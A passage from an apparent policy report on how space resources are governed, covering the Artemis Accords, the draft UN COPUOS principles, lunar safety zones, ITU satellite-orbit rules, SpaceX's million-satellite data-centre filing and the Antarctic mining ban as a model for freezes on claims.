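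NASA wanted the purchase to set a precedent. The soil itself was worth very little to the agency, which already has hundreds of kilograms of better-documented samples. A buyer can get good title only from a seller who has it, so a completed sale would show one government treating a company as the owner of part of the Moon. If other governments didn't protest, lawyers could cite their silence as acceptance. That silence would be weak evidence that they accept larger-scale extraction, because a country might ignore the sale of a jar of dust but object strongly to the removal of a crater's worth of ice.

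In November 2022 Japan issued its first space-resources licence, which authorised ispace to collect lunar soil and transfer it to NASA under one of these sales. ispace's lander crashed in April 2023. Its second lander crashed in June 2025, along with a small rover from its Luxembourg subsidiary that carried a scoop. Lunar Outpost's rover reached the Moon in March 2025 aboard another company's lander, but the lander fell on its side and the rover never got out. Lunar Outpost had received ten cents, the first instalment of its one-dollar payment. Masten had gone bankrupt in 2022.

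None of these attempts delivered any soil. Dealers sell lunar meteorites that fell to Earth, but the only material collected on the Moon that has clearly been sold came from earlier government missions, like the Soviet specks at Sotheby's. Interlune, an American start-up, has larger orders for helium-3, a rare gas that the solar wind deposits in lunar soil. In May 2025 the US Department of Energy agreed to buy three litres for delivery by 2029, and Bluefors, a Finnish company that makes refrigerators for quantum computers, later agreed to buy up to 10,000 litres a year. Interlune hasn't mined any yet. If it does, it will be selling to customers who need the gas, and other governments will have more reason to decide whether they object.

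## The Artemis Accords and the United Nations draft principles

National space-mining laws don't bind other countries or keep their machines away from a company's site, so governments are also trying to write shared rules. The United States drew up the Artemis Accords in 2020 with a few partners, and other countries can sign them as they stand. The UN committee COPUOS, where any member can block a decision, is still negotiating principles. The Accords aren't legally binding, and the principles won't be either.

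### What the signatories agree to

Eight countries signed the Accords on 13 October 2020: Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. These included all four countries that now have space-mining laws. By September 2026 the Accords had 76 signatories.

The Accords are a political commitment rather than a treaty, so most governments can join quickly, without their parliament's approval. But no signatory can take another to court for ignoring them. They also apply only to civil space agencies and those acting for them. A company that mines for its own customers isn't bound by the Accords' principles unless its government writes them into the company's licence.

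In the Accords' section on resources, signatories affirm that extraction does not "inherently" constitute national appropriation under Article II of the Outer Space Treaty. The word "inherently" leaves open the possibility that some extraction does, so a government could sign while believing that emptying a crater would break the treaty. Signatories also promise to tell the United Nations, the public and scientists about their extraction, and to bring what they learn to COPUOS. They don't promise to share proceeds or limit how much they take, and the Accords have no rule for choosing between two competing miners.

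The signatures may still affect the law, because lawyers interpret a treaty partly by how its parties later apply it. Badreddine (2025) argues that states have used such practice to reinterpret Article II of the Outer Space Treaty as permitting mining, and that the debate has moved far from what newly independent states wanted when they helped draft the treaty. But practice settles a treaty's meaning only if it shows that the parties generally agree, and Russia openly disagrees.

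### A safety zone on a polar ridge

The most disputed part of the Accords concerns safety zones. A safety zone is the area in which a signatory's operation, or an accident there, could reasonably cause harmful interference. The signatory tells others about the zone, and the other signatories commit to notify and coordinate with it before operating there.

Dust thrown up by a Moon landing can damage nearby equipment. In 1969 Apollo 12 landed about 160 metres from Surveyor 3, an old robotic lander, and parts of the lander that the astronauts brought home showed that the dust had sandblasted it. NASA has since recommended that new landers touch down at least 2 kilometres from the Apollo sites.

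Suppose an operator puts up a 10-metre solar tower in the middle of a sunlit area 500 metres long and 200 metres wide at the lunar south pole. The operator declares a safety zone with a radius of 2 kilometres, which covers 12.6 square kilometres, about 125 times the sunlit area. A second operator then asks to build a tower at one end of the sunlit area.

If the zone only restricts landings, the second operator can land outside it and drive in. That takes some extra time and equipment, but both operators get to use the ridge, so the zone is a form of coordination.

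The first operator might also object to the second tower's shadow. At the pole the Sun stays within about 1.5 degrees of the horizon, so on level ground a 10-metre tower casts a shadow at least 370 metres long. The sunlit area extends no more than 270 metres from its middle, so the first operator can truthfully claim that a second tower anywhere in the area would sometimes shade its own panels.

The shading wouldn't last long, though. If both towers carry panels 10 metres wide and stand 200 metres apart, the second would partly shade the first for about 11 hours in each lunar day of 29.5 Earth days, or 1.6% of the time. A battery could cover that. The first operator could ask the newcomer to move its tower a little or help pay for the battery, and that would still be coordination. But if it calls the lost 1.6% harmful interference and rejects every position the newcomer proposes, it is in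 effect keeping the newcomer off the ridge without claiming any territory.

Coordination becomes exclusion when the newcomer has no acceptable time, place or method left for using the resource. Refusing a newcomer access to a site would do little harm on an ordinary lunar plain, where the newcomer could build a few kilometres away, but it would do more harm on the best ridges, which have no good substitute.

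Defenders of safety zones reply that the Accords already rule out this behaviour. A zone should fit the operation and its surroundings, and the operator should set its size using accepted science and engineering. The operator must explain the basis for the zone to any signatory that asks, adjust it as the work changes, and end it when the work ends. Signatories also commit to respecting free access to all areas, so others can pass through. On this view, the operator could not keep a 2-kilometre zone around a tower that nobody is landing near. A 50-metre zone would cover only about 8% of the sunlit area.

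This is a good answer to an operator that exaggerates its needs, if the operator cares what other signatories think. Nobody has the authority to rule that a zone is unreasonable. The Accords also don't bind countries that haven't signed them, so China would owe an American operator only the due regard and consultation that the Outer Space Treaty requires.

The reply is less convincing when the operator's needs are genuine and keep growing. A station that melts ice for thirty years can keep its "temporary" zone for that whole period. The total area covered by zones also grows with the industry, even if each zone could be justified on engineering grounds. If one plant needs a zone of one square kilometre and the number of plants doubles every year, the zones would cover about 1,000 square kilometres after ten years.

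A maximum size for safety zones would be harder to stretch. Chile, which has signed the Accords, warned COPUOS in April 2026 that zones could amount to exclusion in practice and suggested borrowing limits from other areas of international law, according to a United Nations transcript. At sea, for example, a safety zone around an oil platform normally can't extend more than 500 metres from it. But 500 metres around the tower would still cover the whole sunlit area, so a useful limit for scarce sites would have to depend on how much of the resource a zone covers.

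### China and Russia's lunar station

China and Russia agreed in 2021 to build the International Lunar Research Station, also planned for the south polar region. Russia's space chief had already dismissed the American lunar programme as too centred on the United States. China had little chance to help write the Accords because a 2011 American law largely bars NASA from working directly with China.

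About a dozen other countries have joined the station project. Its members can also join the Accords, and the Belfer Center's *The New Space Race* points out that Thailand and Senegal belong to both.

So far the partners have focused more on building a base than on writing rules. Their plans include using lunar resources to support missions, but they haven't published an equivalent of the Accords' terms on extraction and safety zones, and neither China nor Russia has a space-mining law. They make their legal arguments in COPUOS, where Russia has been more outspoken than China. In April 2026 Russia objected to national laws that recognise ownership of extracted minerals and to special zones around mining sites. China supported a Group of 77 statement expressing concern about national mining laws, but its own remarks mentioned neither those laws nor the zones. China asked instead for a register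 of operations and for principles that balance the freedom to use resources with the ban on appropriation, which makes sense for a country that expects to need ice at its own base.

If both bases go ahead, two groups of countries could be working near the same few ridges with only the Outer Space Treaty in common. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Shaping Space Governance* argues that having groups operate under different rules would increase the risk of misunderstandings and miscalculations, and that COPUOS is the best place to prevent this.

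### From The Hague to COPUOS

COPUOS could draw on the Building Blocks, which the Hague International Space Resources Governance Working Group adopted in 2019. The group brought together people from governments, companies and universities. Masson-Zwaan, Lefeber and colleagues (2018) explain that it meant the Building Blocks as a basis for negotiating a future system. The Building Blocks treat extraction as permissible if it respects the ban on appropriation, an approach that IISL's *Space Resources* calls a fair balance.

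The Building Blocks would also let an operator register a priority right to search or mine a site, up to a maximum area and for a maximum time. The first operator to arrive would have to accept these limits, but would get more security than a safety zone offers. The group did not want compulsory payments to other countries.

The COPUOS legal subcommittee announced its own working group in June 2021, according to Salmeri. Formal work began in 2023 under a five-year plan (COPUOS 2023). The group's mandate is to develop "initial recommended principles" and to identify further work, which may include actual rules. Steven Freeland, an Australian law professor, wrote the first draft as vice-chair and became chair after the death of Andrzej Misztal, the Polish ambassador who had led the group.

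Freeland's draft, COPUOS's *Initial draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (March 2025), has two parts. The first contains ten principles on whose basic ideas he thought delegates agreed, and the second collects clauses on which he thought they did not. Square brackets mark wording that is still open. UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* lists further versions from July, October and December 2025.

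More drafts appeared during and shortly after the subcommittee's meeting in April 2026. At the meeting, Austria complained that the text still had many brackets and options, and urged the chairs to be bold in updating it. Freeland published a consolidated draft in September. *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026) reports that Freeland chose between earlier alternatives, combined them or removed them, and that members can still change the draft. The 2025 wording described below is therefore not final, but it shows what governments disagree about.

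### Extraction, sharing, priority and information

On extraction, the first part of the March draft repeats the Outer Space Treaty's ban on national appropriation, which everyone can accept. The dispute is over a sentence in the second part, which says, in almost the same words as the Accords, that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". One piece of bracketed text would extend the sentence to using resources, and another would make it subject to the ban.

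South Korea asked for this view to go into the principles, according to the United Nations transcript of a May 2025 meeting. The United States goes further and holds that states and companies may own resources once they have extracted them. Canada argues that the freedom to use space includes its resources. Russia answers that resources are part of outer space, so every rule for outer space applies to them too. Germany, which has signed the Accords, accepts taking scientific samples and limited use of resources to support missions, but thinks that purely commercial mining could put one party's benefit far above everyone else's interests.

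The American side appears to have made progress. Space Renaissance International, an observer at COPUOS, notes with approval in its *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) that delegates provisionally added such wording to the main text in September 2025. The organisation wants private investment in space and thinks investors need this assurance.

The drafts put off the question of sharing benefits. Under them, mining should be "for the benefit and in the interests of all States", a phrase close to the Outer Space Treaty's. Rules for dividing benefits appear only in the second part, in a list of subjects that a later revision might cover. The list also includes giving other states part of the extracted material and creating an international body to license miners. In the July version, *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource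 activities*, Freeland and Ahmed included one member's proposal to explore ways of sharing benefits under the United Nations.

The Group of 77, Brazil, South Africa and China all want the principles to address sharing in some form. The United States told the April 2026 meeting that it was counterproductive to discuss sharing resources that nobody had yet extracted on a large scale. Britain insisted that any transfer of technology must be voluntary. The American argument has some force, since the seabed negotiators spent years on royalties for mines that never opened. But once mining is profitable, the mining countries will have more to lose by agreeing to share.

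Under the drafts, states "shall give priority to" research missions that promote humanity's interests, and to mining that supports them. An optional clause would bar non-scientific activities from interfering with existing scientific ones. Austria strongly supports giving science explicit priority, but by July other delegates had suggested replacing "prioritization" in the heading with "freedom" or "involvement".

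Astronomers and geologists have good reason to want this protection, but it could also help a country hold a site. A country that had laid a telescope wire along a sunlit ridge could cite the clause against anyone who wanted to build a power station there. Neither the March nor the July draft settles who has priority when two miners want the same site. In April the Netherlands was still asking for work on priority rights and a full register of mining activities, much as the Hague group had proposed.

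The draft principles would require states to report the nature, locations and results of their mining to the United Nations, the public and scientists. The bracketed words "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable" also appear in the Outer Space Treaty, so without them the principles would call for more disclosure than the treaty requires. Another clause would require states to report before they start mining. Space Renaissance International supports early notice but wants to protect commercial secrets and respect export controls.

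The Maldives told the April meeting that a planned United Nations repository for information about space activities still had no budget.

### Scale and speed

The March and July drafts set no maximum on how much a state or company may extract, how fast, or from how many sites. The closest provision is an optional clause under which states should "avoid depletion of space resources located at an area" and avoid destroying the celestial body that contains them. Space Renaissance International supports the clause to protect those who arrive later, but wants it implemented through consultation, not by an international authority.

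The clause would at least give other countries grounds to object if a company tried to use up a small asteroid. It would do less to stop one actor from taking most of a resource. A company that left a fifth of the ice in every accessible crater could argue that it had depleted none of them. The clause doesn't mention speed, so the company could take the other four-fifths in as little as two years.

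The definition of space resources could create a bigger gap. Bracketed text in the draft would exclude orbits, radio frequencies and solar energy. Most of the solar system's energy supply would then fall outside the principles, and so might the sunlit polar ridges. A country that covered a ridge with solar panels could argue that it wasn't extracting a space resource. Russia wants a broader concept that includes orbits, energy and the surfaces of celestial bodies, although it accepts that the group can work with a narrower definition for now.

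Some governments have noticed the danger of concentration. In April, Colombia asked members to reduce the risk that the most capable actors would get most of the resources, or control that amounts to ownership. In *Space Resource Activities in the UN*, Vylegzhanin and Muntian (2025) list extraction quotas among the issues on which states have taken positions. They expect the principles to win wide support without resolving the fundamental disagreements.

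### What consensus costs

The Accords took months to write, whereas COPUOS will have spent about six years on its principles if it finishes on time. The longer process has not given the principles legal force. Australia, Britain and Canada proposed wording to confirm that they create no binding rights or obligations, and Britain wants "should" or "will" in place of "shall" throughout. However, COPUOS can offer agreement that includes China and Russia, which matters if their station and the American base end up close together.

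Members gave up some clarity to reach that agreement. The March draft would preserve free access to all areas of the Moon, but its optional clause on safety would let states set up temporary safety zones. If one government tried to keep another from landing on a ridge, both could cite the draft. The zones' name was also unsettled, so the draft has "coordination" in brackets after "safety". Their size and duration are on the list for later revision.

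The Accords have a similar weakness, since India, Brazil and Germany have all signed them without adopting the American view of mining. In April, India delivered the Group of 77's statement of concern about national mining laws. Brazil said it would not make detailed domestic rules for space mining until there was a broad international understanding.

The working group planned up to six meetings before the subcommittee's session in April 2027, starting on 24 September 2026. It aims to reach consensus on the principles by 2027, when its five-year plan ends, according to the United Nations transcript of its report. The group must also recommend next steps. Britain wants a way to review the principles later so that they don't have to cover speculative activities now, such as bringing resources back to Earth for sale. Under the March draft, states could revise them through COPUOS as mining develops.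 But COPUOS would again need consensus, so a country that had meanwhile become the leading miner could block any limit on how much it took.

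## Satellite orbits: a queue, reserved places and speculative filings

Bracketed text in the COPUOS draft would leave out orbits and radio frequencies, which already have their own rules. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, has written rules for satellites since 1963. Most operators get a place in orbit by joining a queue, but since the 1980s every country has also had a place reserved for it. Both arrangements are better evidence than rules for mines that never opened, because governments have used both for decades.

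### Why places run out

A satellite 36,000 kilometres above the equator takes a day to circle the Earth, so it appears to stay still and a fixed dish can point at it. This geostationary orbit is a ring about 265,000 kilometres round. It has plenty of physical room, but radio frequencies are scarce. If two satellites close together serve the same region on the same frequency, a dish on the ground picks up both. Operators often keep such satellites about two degrees apart, or nearly 1,500 kilometres. That spacing gives 180 places around the ring, fewer than half of which are visible from any one country.

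Satellites in low orbits cross the sky in minutes, so operators need constellations of many satellites to provide continuous service. Two constellations on the same frequencies interfere whenever a satellite from each lines up above the same receiver.

### From a filing to a protected place

A company can't apply to the ITU itself. Its government files for it, and Karina (2024), in *Regulatory Process for Satellite Networks/Systems Subject to Coordination*, sets out the steps:

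1. The government sends the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau a request giving the frequencies, the orbit and other technical details. The date matters, because a newcomer must coordinate with those who filed earlier.
2. The Bureau has four months to check the request against the international frequency rules, identify whose systems it might affect, and publish it.
3. Other governments have four months to comment. If one constellation might affect another and the other's government doesn't reply, the rules treat it as unaffected.
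4. The governments negotiate until they have a way to avoid interference.
5. Within seven years of the request, the operator must start using the frequencies and the government must notify the Bureau. A geostationary satellite has to stay at its position for 90 days in a row.

The Bureau then enters the frequencies in the Master International Frequency Register, and other countries must avoid causing them harmful interference. If another country objects and negotiations fail, a government can still ask for an entry, but it must show that it tried to reach agreement and must eliminate any harmful interference that results.

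The ITU calls this procedure "first come, first served". Its constitution also requires "equitable access" to orbits and frequencies, with attention to the needs of developing countries. The two principles are hard to reconcile because the countries that file first are mostly those with satellites to launch.

### The Bogotá Declaration

In December 1976 a group of equatorial states, including Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia and Kenya, tried to get around the queue by claiming the orbit. In the Bogotá Declaration they argued that the geostationary orbit exists because of the Earth's gravity and is therefore a natural resource of the countries beneath it. The Outer Space Treaty doesn't define where outer space begins, so in their view its ban on appropriation didn't apply to the orbit. Anyone who wanted to keep a satellite above their territory would need their permission. The parts of the orbit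 above the high seas would be the common heritage of mankind.

The equatorial countries were right that the Outer Space Treaty doesn't define where space begins. Their argument that gravity ties the geostationary orbit to their territory was much weaker, because the whole Earth's gravity holds a satellite in place, and the same reasoning would let countries claim the Moon's orbit. Most developing countries aren't on the equator, so they had little reason to support a claim that would have given countries such as Colombia control over their access to the orbit.

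The countries with satellites ignored the declaration. Colombia still lists its segment of the orbit in its constitution, but has never been able to charge anyone for using it. In 1982 governments made a small concession to the equatorial states by adding "the geographical situation of particular countries" to the ITU's rule on equitable access, where the phrase remains.

### A place for every country

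Developing countries had more success with a less ambitious demand. At ITU conferences in 1985 and 1988, governments agreed to reserve at least one geostationary position for every member, whether or not it had a satellite. Each reservation includes 800 megahertz of bandwidth in each direction and covers the country's own territory. Earlier conferences had made similar plans for television satellites. Under the current version of those plans, countries in Europe and Africa generally have ten channels each, and those in Asia and the Pacific have twelve.

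The 1988 plan covered only part of the resource. For example, it reserved half of the band between 10.7 and 11.7 gigahertz and left the other half to the queue. Operators were already using the bands it left out, which made the plan much easier for them to accept. The plan also doesn't cover low orbits or the higher frequencies around 20 and 30 gigahertz, where about 2,500 megahertz is available in each direction through the queue.

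A country can't lose its reservation by being slow. If it starts a satellite project in its reserved place and fails to launch within eight years, it gets the reservation back. A new ITU member can also request a place, and the Bureau handles that request before applications still waiting for examination. The new member may have to accept more interference if the orbit has filled up.

Most countries have never put a satellite in their reserved position. A geostationary satellite typically costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which commercial operators usually recover by serving many countries. A satellite that covers only Tonga or Malawi is unlikely to earn that much. Other operators can add satellites in the reserved bands if they protect the existing reservations, and many have applied to do so.

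That protection hasn't always worked. By 2019, interference from later satellites had made the television reservations of some countries, many of them African, barely usable. Governments had to create a special procedure to give those countries priority for replacements. The reservations have still worked better than the Enterprise did, probably because respecting them doesn't require anyone to lend money or sell technology.

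### Tonga's sixteen positions

Between 1988 and 1990, Tonga, a Pacific kingdom of about 100,000 people, filed for sixteen geostationary positions, although it had no satellites. Its agent, a company called Tongasat, planned to rent them out. Intelsat, which then ran most international satellite links, objected, as did several governments. Tonga settled for six positions, and Tongasat offered them at about $2 million a year each.

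Filings like these became known as "paper satellites". They have value because later applicants must coordinate with whoever holds them, even if no satellite has been built. Tonga had a reasonable defence, since it had broken no rule and a small country had few other ways to benefit from the queue. But the rent would have come from other users of the orbit, many of them also in developing countries, and Tonga had done nothing to make the positions more useful.

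The ITU responded by making filings harder to fake. Since 1997 governments have had to name the satellite's manufacturer and launch company and give the dates of the contracts, or lose the filing. The ITU also charges for filings received after November 1998, but the fee only covers its costs, which is too little to deter anyone who expects to collect millions in rent. Each country also gets one free filing a year.

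Governments also found ways to keep a place without a firm plan to use it. According to an ITU (2015) conference paper, some repeated their advance notices every 18 months, and others sent in several coordination requests. If they gave up on a filing, no rule made them withdraw it before its seven years ran out. An operator could also hold several positions by moving one satellite between them, since 90 days at each was enough to count as use. In 2015 governments began requiring operators to disclose such moves.

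### The 2019 deadlines

Constellations made the problem much bigger. Governments had been filing for systems of hundreds or thousands of satellites since 2011, according to ITU's *Connecting the world and beyond*, and a single satellite could be enough to secure the frequencies for all of them. In 2019 an ITU conference set deadlines for deploying the rest of a constellation in the main commercial bands.

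| Satellites in orbit | Deadline after filing |
|---|---|
| The first | 7 years |
| 10% | 9 years |
| 50% | 12 years |
| 100% | 14 years |

An operator that misses a deadline loses rights in proportion to the shortfall, as SpaceNews explained at the time. Suppose it files for 10,000 satellites and must have 1,000 in orbit after nine years. If it has 600 by then, it keeps rights to only 6,000. If it still has 600 after fourteen years, it keeps rights to only 600.

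These rules don't prevent large speculative filings. In 2021 Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites, and it will be years before the first deadline can cut that number. The rules also don't limit how many satellites one operator can ask for. The percentages are calculated from the operator's own request, so a company that can launch 100,000 satellites in time can keep 100,000 places. The deadlines are a good defence against an actor that holds places speculatively, as Tonga did, but they don't stop one that can fill the orbit before anyone else gets there.

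Regulators can also relax their deadlines. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellite operators, had given Amazon until 30 July 2026 to launch half of its 3,232 broadband satellites. Space Daily's *The FCC just gave Amazon a pass on its Kuiper deadline* (2026) reported that the agency waived the deadline despite SpaceX's opposition but imposed a 20-month spectrum penalty.

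### A million data centres

On 30 January 2026 SpaceX asked the FCC for permission to launch up to one million satellites that would work as AI data centres. It had about 11,000 satellites in orbit by November. In its application, SpaceX described the project as a first step towards a civilisation that can harness the Sun's full power. The satellites would orbit at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 kilometres, many in almost constant sunlight, and would communicate mainly by laser.

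SpaceX also asked for exemptions, listed in the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). It wanted to face no deployment deadlines, to post no bond of the kind the FCC uses to discourage operators from abandoning their plans, and to have its application considered separately instead of in a round with competing ones. Together, these exemptions would have let it hold a million places for as long as it liked at very little cost.

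The American Astronomical Society objected, as did Amazon and Viasat, which run competing satellite networks. Opponents raised radio interference, crowding, debris and the effect on the night sky. The Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, asked the FCC to examine how so many satellites burning up would affect the atmosphere. SpaceX replied in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) that it needed the system to meet surging demand for AI computing.

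The FCC approved all one million satellites on 25 November but set deadlines. SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, 10% by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040 (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*). These intervals match the ITU's. They are generous by the FCC's own standards, since SpaceX has twelve years to launch half of its constellation and Amazon had six.

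According to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*, the satellites also can't go above 1,002 kilometres and can use the approved radio frequencies only for backup and emergency control. SpaceX can't claim protection from other operators' interference, and must stop any transmission that causes harmful interference until it fixes the problem. The FCC put off deciding whether some satellites could avoid burning up in the atmosphere at the end of their lives. It ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction, though the astronomers had pointed out that no other licensing agency could consider them.

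Other countries had no vote on any of this, and the ITU may not give them much say either. The ITU's *Non geostationary satellite systems* describes the agency's mandate as coordinating spectrum and preventing harmful interference. Its rules cover frequencies only up to 3,000 gigahertz, and the infrared lasers that satellites normally use operate at around 200,000 gigahertz. The operator of a constellation that needs radio only as a backup therefore has much less to negotiate, however much room the satellites take up. If SpaceX spread a million satellites evenly over the approved altitudes, each would have a cube of space about 68 kilometres across, which it would cross in nine seconds. In practice, the satellites would cluster in the orbits that get the most sunlight.

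### Whether they would pay

SpaceX may never launch most of the satellites it has filed for. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) compares the five-year cost of one gigawatt of computing on the ground and in orbit. Chips account for $25.6 billion of the total in every case.

| Type of data centre | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Orbit, at $250 per kilogram launched | $48.2 billion |
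| Orbit, at $100 | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, at $50 | $30.3 billion |
| Earth, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| Earth, with its own solar and gas power | $36.8 billion |
| Earth, off-grid with full battery backup | $42.5 billion |

Computing in orbit becomes competitive when launch prices fall to about $100 per kilogram, compared with roughly $1,500 when Forethought published the model. Reaching $100 would take a Starship whose two stages each fly about ten times, carrying 150 tonnes of cargo at $14 million a flight. The $100 case also assumes equipment 17% lighter than on the ground and satellites that last five years. Nobody would repair them, so about 9% of the computing power would fail each year.

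At $100 per kilogram, orbit is only 7% cheaper than a data centre on the grid, so fairly small errors could reverse the result. One critic has argued in print that the five-year schedule makes orbit look better than it should. The owner of a building on Earth can keep old chips running if they are still useful, or replace them early and keep the building. In orbit, the whole satellite has to come down. The same critic thought the model's $4 billion for satellite parts other than chips, solar panels and radiators was very optimistic. If those parts cost $8 billion, the saving at $100 per kilogram would disappear.

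Forethought doubts that orbital data centres will matter much before 2030, but thinks they could house most new computing capacity during the 2030s, even without transformative AI. At full size, a constellation of satellites that last five years would need 200,000 replacements a year, or nearly 550 a day. That is far more than any launch company can manage today, including SpaceX, which dominates the market. But SpaceX doesn't need the forecast to be right, because it has seven years to launch one satellite, and if launch prices fall as it hopes, it will already have permission for the rest.

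### What changes with ore

Satellite operators follow the ITU's rules partly because an operator that ignores its neighbours may ruin their signals and have its own ruined too. Even a fairly weak country that arrives late can therefore disrupt the leader's signals, which gives the leader a reason to negotiate. A company mining ice in a crater doesn't need its rivals' cooperation in the same way. Rivals at the same site might obstruct each other, but one that hasn't arrived yet can't interfere with the mining.

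Mistakes are also easier to correct in orbit than in mining. When a satellite comes down or moves out of the way, someone else can use its place, so governments could in principle take positions back from a country that had too many. Debris is an exception, because a bad collision can spoil an orbit for decades. Once a company has used up an ore deposit, a later agreement can share only the money from it.

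The ITU's register and its requirement for real contracts before a claim counts would both be useful for mining. Its deadlines would suit mining less well. They keep orbits from sitting empty, but a similar use-or-lose rule for minerals would push companies to dig sooner, and the fastest company could comply most easily.

Reserving places for latecomers might work better for minerals than for orbits, because it should waste less. An orbital position left empty for thirty years means thirty years of lost service, but ice left in a crater can still be mined later. This depends on somebody being able to keep the leader from mining the reserved deposits.

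## Delaying large claims: freezes, triggers and temporary rules

One way to keep a leader from mining reserved deposits is for everyone to put off taking resources on a large scale until governments agree how to handle it. MacAskill suggests several ways to do this in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, though he says nobody has examined them closely.

### What MacAskill proposes

MacAskill expects that, by default, whoever grabs space resources first will keep them indefinitely ("seizers keepers"). He thinks widespread expansion may happen only a few years after people realise it is coming, so he wants restrictions in place beforehand.

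Governments could ban the use of certain resources, or of more than a set quantity. They could also require a company to get several countries' approval before claiming or using anything. A quantity limit would still allow research bases and small mines. Requiring approval is more flexible, but if it had to be unanimous, any rival could block the project.

Either rule could be set to take effect only after a trigger event. MacAskill's examples of triggers are the start of an intelligence explosion, meaning very fast AI progress driven by AI itself, and a space economy worth 1% of Earth's. Governments that think fast expansion is very unlikely would see little downside in accepting such a rule, since they wouldn't expect it to apply.

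He also suggests adding a clause to new space laws that would require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or claims anything there. Nobody is about to go, so he doubts many people would object. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* similarly argues that countries care little about gains in the far future and so can be generous about them, though it admits that this isn't obviously true in practice. The clause would cover almost all the resources anyone could ever use, but it wouldn't stop a country from taking the asteroid belt. Governments would also have to enforce it before launch, because they probably couldn't catch a fast probe afterwards.

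MacAskill wants major new laws to expire unless legislators renew them, perhaps after 20 years. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years. But an industry that doubled every year would grow about a million-fold in 20 years, so MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after the world had done a certain amount of computing.

### How Antarctica got its freeze

By the 1950s seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims and reserved the right to make their own. In December 1959 these nine countries signed the Antarctic Treaty with Belgium, Japan and South Africa.

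Under Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty (1959), countries do not have to give up their claims or recognise anyone else's, but they cannot make new claims or enlarge old ones. Nothing a country does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force, such as building research stations, helps or hurts its claim. Countries with a vote under the treaty can also send inspectors to any station at any time.

Beck, a historian of Antarctic politics, gives two reasons why the Antarctic Treaty negotiations succeeded. Scientists from rival countries had just worked together in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year, a research programme of 1957–58, and relations between East and West were improving. Altruism apparently played little part, since each party stood to lose something without a treaty, though they gained little from having one.

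The Antarctic Treaty didn't mention minerals. In June 1988, after six years of talks, its voting countries adopted a convention that would have allowed mining under very strict environmental conditions. The convention could take effect only if all seven countries with territorial claims in Antarctica joined, so each had a veto.

Australia used its veto in May 1989. Hawke, Evans and Richardson (1989), in *Protection of the Antarctic Environment*, conceded that the convention was "very much better than no protective regime", but announced that Australia would not sign it and would seek a complete ban. They also promised to prolong an existing moratorium, which was due to end when the convention took effect. France soon joined the campaign. Environmentalists feared that any procedure for allowing mining, however rigorous, would lead to mining, as Anderson reported in *Antarctic Treaty Talks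 Break Down As Scientists Debate Impact Of Mining*. Two oil spills early that year, from the *Exxon Valdez* in Alaska and the *Bahía Paraíso* in Antarctica, strengthened their case. Nineteen states signed the convention but none ratified it, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*.

Governments negotiated a replacement in less than a year. The United States held up the signing in June 1991, when the other 25 voting countries were ready (*U.S. Blocks Treaty to Protect Antarctica*, Los Angeles Times). A British minister told Parliament that the Americans wanted more time to consider how the parties could amend a ban (Hansard, 1991). In July, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would sign (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991). The parties adopted the protocol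 that October, and it took effect in January 1998, once all 26 voting countries had ratified it.

### How the mining ban can end

Article 7 of the protocol bans "any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research". The ban has no time limit, as the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* points out, though people often call it a 50-year ban. Until 2048, every voting country would have to agree to lift it. After that, any one of them can call a review conference.

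The Centre for International Law's *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991) sets the conditions for lifting the mining ban. A majority of the parties would have to vote for this, including three-quarters of the 26 countries that had a vote in 1991, so seven of those could block it. Three-quarters of the current voting countries would then have to ratify the change, including all of the original 26. The change would also have to come with binding rules for deciding whether anyone could mine, and on what terms.

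A country that loses patience has one way out. If a conference votes to lift the ban but the change hasn't taken effect within three years, any party can leave the protocol on two years' notice, so the earliest possible exit is in 2053. Green Left's *U.S. targets last wilderness* complained at the time that the United States had forced the other countries to let any one country leave after 50 years and start mining. The final text is stricter, because a country can use this exit only after a large majority has voted to lift the ban.

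Governments gave up fairly little by banning mining in Antarctica. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Polar Prospects*, a study for the US Congress, forecast no Antarctic oil field or mine for about three decades, if ever. The ban also spared governments from deciding who would collect royalties on land that several of them claimed. The states that might have mined there agreed to the ban, whereas the 1969 seabed moratorium passed despite objections from the countries closest to mining the seabed.

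The Antarctic ban can't show that a freeze would hold once mining became profitable, but two of its features would be useful in space. First, a party that suspects another of mining can take the dispute to binding arbitration, and the tribunal can order emergency measures within two months of its chair's appointment. Second, the ban stays in force until mining rules replace it, so a country that wants to mine has a reason to help write them. By contrast, the State Department read the Moon Agreement as giving the leading miner a reason to delay the rules.

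Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty would be harder to copy. Governments could agree that mining during a freeze gives nobody a better claim to a site later. That would work for a sunlit ridge, which is still there when the freeze ends, but denying later claims wouldn't protect the ice in a crater, which a company could use up during the freeze.

### Intelsat's temporary terms

Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network, is MacAskill's example of a successful temporary arrangement. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes its history. In the early 1960s the United States was far ahead in satellite communications and could have built a network alone. It wanted partners because a shared system would win more goodwill in the Cold War and other countries would have to build or permit the ground stations. In August 1964 it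 signed interim agreements with Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries.

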